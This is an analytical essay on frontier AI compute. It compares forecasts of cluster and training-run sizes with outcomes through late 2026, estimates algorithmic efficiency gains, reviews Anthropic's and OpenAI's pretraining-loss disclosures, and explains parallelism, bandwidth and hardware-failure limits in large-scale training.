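Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has since doubled every seven months, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, which is almost exactly the rate he assumed. By November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100e. His prediction for 2026 is the most impressive in the table, because he made it two years ahead, when the largest sites were about a tenth of the size. He had hints of what was coming, though, including a rumour of a cluster of 1.4 million H100e in Kuwait.

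Epoch AI had an easier task because the sites it described were already under construction. It got the size of Colossus 2 almost right but expected construction to go faster than it did. The site was supposed to pass a gigawatt of total power in February 2026. In April it had about 560,000 H100e, which would need only about half a gigawatt by Epoch AI's power estimates. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach a gigawatt in July. By the middle of the year, Epoch AI expected the site's last big expansion, to a million H100e, in November.

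Clusters reached the CSIS range within about a year. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the developer Anthropic, reached 300,000 H100e in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026. CSIS counted GPUs rather than H100e, but the result is the same by that measure. If Colossus 2 consists mainly of GB200s and GB300s, it holds around 600,000 of them.

Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028 is in more doubt. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would pass 6 million H100e in January 2028 and 10 million that summer. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. Developers could still announce a bigger site, but a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so work on one for late 2028 would have to begin about now.

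### How the forecasts for single runs did

The largest training run with a widely cited public estimate is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and as of July 2026 knew of no larger run. Under the earlier assumptions, that much compute would require 146,000 H100s running for 100 days.

Grok 4 was close to the expected path when it came out. Applying Aschenbrenner's growth rate to GPT-4's compute from August 2022 gives about 6 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025. The same rate gives 2 × 10^27 for August 2026, four times the largest known run. Epoch AI's fivefold trend, starting from Grok 4, would put the largest run at about 5 × 10^27 by now. A larger run that no outsider could measure may well have taken place. The public evidence is therefore too thin to prove that the trend has broken, but it doesn't support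 the idea that single runs have grown as fast as sites.

Forecasts of the number of large runs may fare no better. Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that 30 was too high.

The owner of a million-chip site can divide the chips among several uses instead of devoting them all to one training run. In April 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026). Colossus 2 also supplies computing power to Anthropic under an agreement that involves about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Developers have also put a great deal of compute into experiments. Sholto Douglas,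 an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, said that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large run. The article adds that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. That result gave other developers little reason to hurry into a bigger run.

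Two larger runs are known to be coming, and both are late. SpaceXAI planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 with 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4, but had not released it by early December. 凤凰网 reports that the company spent six to eight months rewriting its training software, and that Musk has not said whether Grok 5 will be the model with 6 trillion parameters or the one with 10 trillion. Neither parameter count is enough to work out the size of the run.

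On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had deliberately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) gives the new start as January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is modest relative to the compute trend, since at fivefold growth a year the largest run grows about 20 percent in six weeks.

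Vladimir Nesov, who writes regularly about compute on the forum LessWrong, guessed in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the delayed run will use around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. A run of that size would need some 440,000 H100s or 174,000 GB300s for 100 days. He also suggested about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Fable 5.0, which would place that model below Grok 4. Nesov is an outsider who inferred these figures partly from Anthropic's prices, and he had just lowered several of his estimates after Anthropic's disclosure.

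Epoch AI forecast that a single run would use 2.5 million H100e by November 2027. Over 100 days, that many chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP, 17 times Grok 4's total and nearly six times Nesov's guess. The only campus on Epoch AI's site list that would be big enough by then is in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and it should reach 3.5 million H100e in the middle of that month. Unless a developer combines several sites, a run of this size will probably happen a year or more later than forecast.

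Harithas's argument about export controls depends on the size of training runs rather than sites. He believed that China could already assemble enough smuggled, weakened and domestic chips to match the leading American clusters, but he expected this "scrappy patchwork approach" to fail once each model required millions of GPUs. In late 2026 the largest known run was still in the low hundreds of thousands of H100e.

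### What could stop the growth before 2030

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates the growth of the largest installations to 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power in June 2030. According to the paper, the chips and the money are attainable. The power is harder to secure, because 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that John Ketchum, head of the utility NextEra, has said some locations could readily support one gigawatt but five would take some work.

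Aschenbrenner agreed that power was the tightest constraint and thought natural gas could relieve it. The cluster he forecast for 2030 would draw 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of American electricity production. He calculated that the Marcellus and Utica gas fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to generate nearly 150 gigawatts. Supplying the cluster would take roughly $100 billion of power plants and about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in under a year. Developers have since taken up the idea on a smaller scale. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on his predictions, reports that Meta has ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion.

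Besides fuel, power supply depends on equipment and labor. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes how companies used to save time by taking over the electrical equipment of old steel mills and car factories. They now build from scratch and compete with one another for components and skilled workers. Power is therefore more likely to delay the largest single sites than to limit total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that 10 gigawatts spread over many locations could support a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4, if training across sites works.

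The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023, by Epoch AI's count. Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year forever on that supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's total at around 20 million H100e. If that total also grows 2.5 times a year, it will reach nearly 800 million in mid-2030. A run that continued the fivefold trend from Grok 4 would use 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP by then. Even if it lasted 8.6 months, it would occupy about 175 million H100e, more than a fifth of the world's total, compared with about 1 percent for Grok 4.

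One developer might manage that, but several could not do so while also serving their users. Aschenbrenner expected chipmakers to respond by building dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, and saw memory and advanced packaging as the immediate bottlenecks. Without such an expansion, the fivefold trend would have to slow around the end of the decade even if power were unlimited.

**Data.** At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^28 FLOP needs 183 trillion tokens, almost 12 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. If a developer had only Meta's 15.6 trillion and put the rest of the compute into a larger model, the formula for loss would give 1.855. A run with enough data could reach that loss with about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, so the shortage would waste more than four-fifths of the compute.

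However, the formula assumes that each token is fresh text. Developers can train on the same text more than once, or use reinforcement learning, which produces new material as the model attempts tasks. They also look for data beyond the public web. Musk, for example, plans to train Grok 5 on everything that SpaceX has recorded in 25 years of engineering. A lack of text seems more likely to change what developers use compute for than to stop them from using it.

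*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, counting energy, staff and only the share of the hardware's life that each run used up. At that pace, the largest run would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, which fits its estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5 times. If the largest run costs a billion dollars in 2027, the largest in 2030 would cost $14 billion at the slower rate and $43 billion at the faster one.

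Building the site costs much more than using it for a few months. At $30 billion per gigawatt, which Epoch AI gives as typical, a 9-gigawatt campus would cost $270 billion. A developer can recover some of that by renting out capacity or serving customers between runs, so what it can afford to build depends on revenue from its whole business. Epoch AI expects that Anthropic and OpenAI can keep growing quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once that share can't rise any further, scaling at the same pace would require AI to transform the economy.

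## How better algorithms change the number of chips needed

A developer can also get more out of its existing chips by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means using less computation to reach a given level of capability. One prominent estimate is that better methods cut the computation needed about sixfold each year. Anthropic credits such gains for keeping most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP, less than a fifth of the computation estimated for Grok 4.

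### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Training Gopher took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, but by the corrected loss formula, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would reach the same loss with half as much compute. Knowing the better ratio would have halved the number of chips needed to reach that loss by the same deadline.

Researchers usually measure efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computation is needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, as the benchmark. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less computation, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains come to nearly 500-fold.

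Language models seem to have improved faster. A 2024 analysis of several hundred of them found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) set out to explain that gain. Newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The paper cites a critic who argued that correcting for this could reduce the total tenfold, which would still leave a doubling every year.

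### The sixfold estimate

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability rather than loss. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, because any one test soon becomes too easy to distinguish the best models. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a capability and each test a difficulty, and predicts a score of 50 percent when the two are equal. GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

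They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The quality of the training method is b, and k is how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, using four models from each generation that shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's rise in b with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

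The uncertainty is large, mostly because of k. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. They also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not those were the most capable, and found a ninefold yearly gain, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

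The most capable models improved by 0.55 a year in total, so by this estimate algorithms provided slightly over half of the progress and compute the rest. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a higher guess of 60 to 80 percent for the share from algorithms. A developer that stopped adding chips would therefore keep improving its models, at perhaps half the previous speed or a little more.

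### Gains that depend on scale

Some better methods help large runs more than small ones, a difference that a single yearly rate does not show. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a mixture-of-experts design might be only 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

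Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training small models, removing one modern improvement at a time and measuring how much more computation the model needed. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. Adding others from the literature still left the total below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold. The improvements also overlapped. Their separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but together they gave only 7.9-fold.

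Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to transformers and Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between parameters and training text, both of which help more at larger scales, made up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

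The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. If it holds, developers with more compute have gained more from algorithmic progress than those with less. Part of what looks like steady progress would also be a result of growing budgets, and would slow if budgets stopped growing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own method assumes equal gains at every scale and that they lacked the data to test this.

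### What a sixfold gain does to a large run

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that requires a training run of 10^27 FLOP today will require one thirty-sixth as much compute in two years, or about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A 100-day run using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization would then need about 8,100 H100s instead of 292,000. About 3,200 GB300s, enough to fill 45 racks, could do the same work.

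The result is very sensitive to the rate, because two years of gains square it.

| Yearly gain | Basis | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Ho and colleagues, low end | 10^27 | 292,000 |
| 3× | Epoch AI's assumption for run lengths | 1.1 × 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8,100 |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
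| 50× | Ho and colleagues, high end | 4 × 10^23 | 120 |

The first and last rows are hard to believe, but the middle three all have some support and differ by a factor of nine. Scale dependence would raise the number of chips needed, since a method that saves a factor of 36 on a very large run may save less on a smaller one. The calculation also assumes that whoever trains the later model knows the better methods, which leading developers often keep secret.

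### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, disclosed the company's figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, he wrote, including some that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on X, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. McCandlish also confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to backslashN.

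A 10^26 FLOP training run needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, held over 20 times that much computing power in March 2026. A company with a huge fleet can therefore train frontier models on a small part of it.

The word "most" allows for important exceptions. Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, are below that threshold. If he is right, the strongest Claude models on sale are among the exceptions. Anthropic has not published a FLOP total for each model, so outsiders can't check.

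The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic sells. The disclosure gives no upper bound on how much compute the three internal models used.

A model's own total also leaves out some of the computation used to make it, such as failed runs and experiments. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5, a larger model. If so, some of the computation behind Opus 4.8 went into training Mythos 5. The number format used in training is unknown too. Training with 8-bit numbers would reduce the number of H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP from 29,000 to about 18,500.

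Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has been fast enough in recent years to account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. That prediction goes further than the disclosure. If Mythos and Fable did exceed 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic's lead in 2026 depended partly on larger runs.

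The disclosure is consistent with rapid efficiency gains but cannot establish their rate. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, matching Grok 4 a year after its release would take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model of that quality trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would be unsurprising by mid-2026. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 had to be better than Grok 4. But Grok 4 used its compute less effectively than rivals such as GPT-5, so it is an easy standard to beat.

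### Why outside estimates ran high

McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Nesov's revisions show how this can happen. He had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly by using Anthropic's prices to estimate what the models cost to run, and that cost to estimate their size. This method requires guessing how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips during inference. If utilization is lower than assumed, each parameter costs more to run, so a model sold at a given price must be smaller than estimated.

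| Assumption for the Opus 4 series | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Inference utilization | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total FLOP by the rule of 6 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |

Halving the tokens per parameter halves the total. The smaller model halves it again, because at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute rises with the square of a model's size. Together, two moderate errors made the total four times too high. Nesov chose the new values to fit the disclosure, so their agreement with it doesn't confirm them.

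Training compute can also be estimated from the power supply. According to an estimate on the LessWrong page for *My picture of the present in AI*, 300 megawatts can power 200,000 H100s, with a combined 8-bit speed of about 4 × 10^20 operations per second. Running them for three months at 40 percent utilization gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which the page describes as a reasonable figure for Mythos. The disclosure doesn't contradict this figure, since Mythos may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. But the method calculates how much compute a company could use if it gave all those chips to one run for three months. The result is too high if the company divides the chips among several jobs, trains for less time or uses 16-bit numbers.

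### Pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI had published comparable records two weeks before Anthropic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss. The company measured each model before reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of text from its own code that it had kept out of training.

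METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Leaving OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit, it found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the acceleration is 4-fold to 10-fold, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The average probability of the correct token rose from about 40 percent for GPT-4o to 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model.

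Steady growth in compute cannot explain the acceleration, because additional compute reduces loss by less and less. OpenAI may have made its training runs much larger, improved its methods, or trained on more code, which would help on a test made of code. Loss alone is not enough to tell which. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research and development. Nesov guesses that pretraining methods new in 2026 are equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute.

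Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, but by a smaller factor. They fell about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) to Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250), then about 0.04 a year to the internal model of November 2026 (0.225). This doubling depends on unreleased models, which METR's fit for OpenAI excludes.

The two companies' losses are not on the same scale, partly because the companies use different test data. Anthropic's models also split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss on each token (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Comparisons within one company are safer. Kaplan compared both companies' losses with a capability score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Ho and colleagues' method produces.

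| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, because reinforcement learning improved it after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Loss therefore does not capture a large share of algorithmic progress. METR also found that capability scores had not accelerated as much as loss. A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that algorithmic efficiency is growing seven times as fast, but it is a reason to suspect that the sixfold estimate, which relies on models released up to 2025, is too low for 2026.

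### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Falling compute requirements help both small and large developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model each year, which benefits the largest developers too.

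In their model, performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts an investment i into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Both functions improve over time, so the same investment yields more performance for everyone. Unless performance reaches a ceiling, whoever invests the most stays ahead and tends to discover new capabilities first.

Suppose one developer has 292,000 H100s and another has 20,000. In 100 days, the first can complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP and the second one of about 7 × 10^25. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, then after two years the smaller developer can train a model that would take 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, which is more than the larger developer can manage now. By then, the larger developer can train one that would take 3.6 × 10^28. The ratio between them is still 14.6, which corresponds to about 0.45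 points on Ho and colleagues' scale, somewhat less than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The delay before the smaller developer catches up with any given model is the logarithm of that ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain:

delay in years = ln(14.6) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.5

The smaller developer can match the larger one's model after 2.4 years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or after 1.2 years if they become nine times as efficient. Both figures assume that neither developer's fleet of chips grows. If the larger developer multiplies its compute by five in a year, it will have 73 times as much as the smaller one, which will then need 2.4 years to match the new model even with sixfold yearly efficiency gains. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others.

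The delay also depends on how quickly methods spread. Leading developers employ many of the researchers who find improvements, and can lengthen the delay by keeping the results secret. Leaks and theft shorten it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that if developers agreed to limit how far their models' loss could fall but kept doing research, they would accumulate unused methods that others could steal. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to train an equivalent model.

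Nesov's guesses illustrate the access effect. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, then training an equivalent model now takes 10^26 FLOP, or 29,000 H100s for 100 days instead of 88,000. Few organisations have even 29,000, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

### Compute for finding better algorithms

Kaplan argues that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Even when final training runs are small, researchers need chips to discover the methods that make them small. They use chips to test ideas, generate training data and try out reinforcement learning, and most of this compute isn't counted in a released model's total. Kaplan doesn't break down how much compute these uses take. Other inputs also matter, including researchers' labor.

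The best support for his view is that some algorithmic improvements produce larger gains at larger scales. In Davidson's example, a test at 10^20 FLOP would take about three H100s for a day and show a gain of 1.1 times, which a team might dismiss as noise. The fourfold gain appears only at 10^25 FLOP, where a single test takes 2,900 H100s for 100 days. A developer with few chips could miss such an improvement altogether, while one with a large fleet has enough chips to run such tests even if several fail.

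This advantage helps more with discovering a method than with copying it. A developer that learns the method from a publication, a former employee or a stolen file can skip most of the experiments and needs chips mainly for its own training run. Reducing the compute needed for a training run therefore lowers the number of chips needed to follow the frontier more than the number needed to lead it.

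## Whether the chips must be in one place

The 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP all have to work on the same model. Developers have usually put the chips on one campus. During pretraining the chips have to exchange results every few seconds, and some of them every few milliseconds, so slow links would leave them idle.

### How engineers divide a training run

A large model does not fit on one chip. Patel and Nishball estimate that the weights of a model like GPT-4, plus the records the training software keeps for each weight, occupy up to 10.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 135 H100s. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, as well as the text.

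Data parallelism splits each batch, the text the model processes between two updates of its weights, among several copies of the model. Each copy uses its share to compute a gradient, a list with one correction for every weight. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same update, which completes one step.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer of the model across chips, so each chip holds a slice of each table of weights. Each chip then computes only part of each sum, and the chips must combine their parts before the calculation can continue. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each chip a block of consecutive layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. Mixture-of-experts models also allow expert parallelism, in which chips hold different experts and send each token to the chip with the right expert.

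| Method | What chips send | How often | Usual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial sums | Several times per layer | Inside one server |
| Pipeline | Results of a block of layers | At each boundary between blocks | Between nearby servers |
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | Between groups of servers or buildings |

Distance rules out tensor parallelism between sites but hardly affects data parallelism. A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a round trip over 1,000 km takes 10 milliseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that multiplying two tables took about a millisecond in the training of Falcon-180B, a large open model. Chips that had to combine sums over 1,000 km after each multiplication would be idle more than 90 percent of the time. A full training step takes far longer, about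 20 seconds in Meta's experiments with up to 98,000 GPUs, so a delay of 10 milliseconds per step would not matter.

Bandwidth is the harder requirement for data parallelism. With 16-bit numbers, one gradient for Llama 3.1 405B contains 6.5 trillion bits. Sending it takes 1.8 hours at a billion bits per second, but under a second at 10 trillion bits per second.

Pipeline parallelism sends less data but wastes time while the first results travel down the line. With *p* blocks of layers and a batch cut into *m* pieces, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for this share of the time:

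idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

When the model is split into 16 blocks and the batch into 16 pieces, chips are idle 48 percent of the time. Cutting the batch into 64 pieces reduces that to 19 percent, and newer schedules can nearly eliminate idle time.

Short links are also cheaper. In 2024, optical transceivers that reached up to 2 km could cost 2.5 times as much as those limited to 50 meters, and longer-range ones cost at least ten times as much. Patel and Nishball describe a Meta design that joined eight groups of chips with links only a seventh as fast as those inside each group.

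Large training clusters have for some time occupied a campus rather than a single building. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, write that a cluster of that size inevitably spans several buildings. In Meta's network, messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building and uses data parallelism between buildings.

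### How far adding chips can help

A developer that adds more copies of the model needs to give them something to read. A larger batch makes the gradient more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + b_crit/b)

Here *b* is the batch size and b_crit is the critical batch size. A batch of the critical size achieves half the maximum progress per step, so no larger batch can more than double that progress. A batch ten times the critical size achieves 91 percent of the maximum, so ten times as many chips make each step only 1.8 times as useful.

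The critical batch size grows with the amount of training text. *Power Lines* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens, that gives 36 million. The estimate comes from a model with only 302 million parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 with batches of up to 63 million tokens, although the formula gives 35 million for that model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that model size makes little difference to the critical batch size. According to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), the critical size rises during a run, so a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them later.

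Once the batch is as large as is useful, adding chips can only shorten each step. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s would take 2.2 seconds to train Llama 3.1 405B on 36 million tokens, and a million H100s would take 0.22 seconds. Exchanging the gradients does not speed up in the same way, so it takes a growing share of each step.

Signal delays set a final limit on the size of a training run, because layers and steps must run in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication and the message that goes with it. A model with 100 layers needs about 400 multiplications in sequence per step, so each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips are used. At most 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens per batch and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

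Limited bandwidth causes trouble at a much smaller scale. In the simulation of H100s, utilization falls noticeably for three-month runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. The lower figure is 40 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and would take about 5.8 million H100s running for 100 days. Both limits are rough because they depend on the square of the batch size. If batches can grow as fast as DeepSeek's early research suggested, the bandwidth limit rises to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The simulation also assumes that no chip ever fails. Still, the limits are so far above current runs that they are of little use for judging clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

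### How often the hardware fails

Failures are a more immediate problem. In ordinary data parallelism, every copy of the model must finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken chip can stop them all. Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or once every 3.1 hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes about 78 percent of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) lists the main causes as faulty GPUs (30.1 percent) and their memory (17.2 percent).

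The table compares that run with later and larger ones. The last two rows are simulations that assume each chip fails once a year.

| Job | Chips | Time between failures | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, full restart | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, partial restart | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |
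| Google DeepMind, one group | 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 58% |
| Google DeepMind, eight groups | 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 88% |

Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes at about 100,000 GPUs, leaving 8 of every 18 minutes for training. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta's solution is to restart only the copy of the model that contains the fault while the others continue. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause to 3 minutes. The team checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

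The figure of 44 percent may be pessimistic. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would have a failure every 50 minutes, and 10-minute restarts would leave 80 percent of the time for training. Failure rates also vary widely between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. That is only about three times the interval for Llama 3, which used 16 times as many GPUs.

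Other teams are working on the same problem. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 600,000 GPUs, duplicating work so that healthy servers could make up for failed ones. This method took 40 to 50 percent less time than traditional replication, but required two to three times as much computation as a run without duplication. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that spreads each message over many paths and avoids broken links. OpenAI and Microsoft use it in their largest training clusters, and it has prevented many network faults from interrupting a run.

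A smaller cluster avoids most of this trouble. If chips failed as often as they did in Llama 3's training, a 10,000-chip cluster would run for about five hours between failures. ByteDance ran a job on 9,600 GPUs for three months, and it was training 97 percent of the time.

### Training across several sites

Meta's solution to failures makes the copies of the model less dependent on one another, so they are also easier to put in different places. Google has spread training across sites for years. It trained the first Gemini models on groups of 4,096 TPUs in several data centers, with data parallelism between the groups. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings in the same way. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the approach on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

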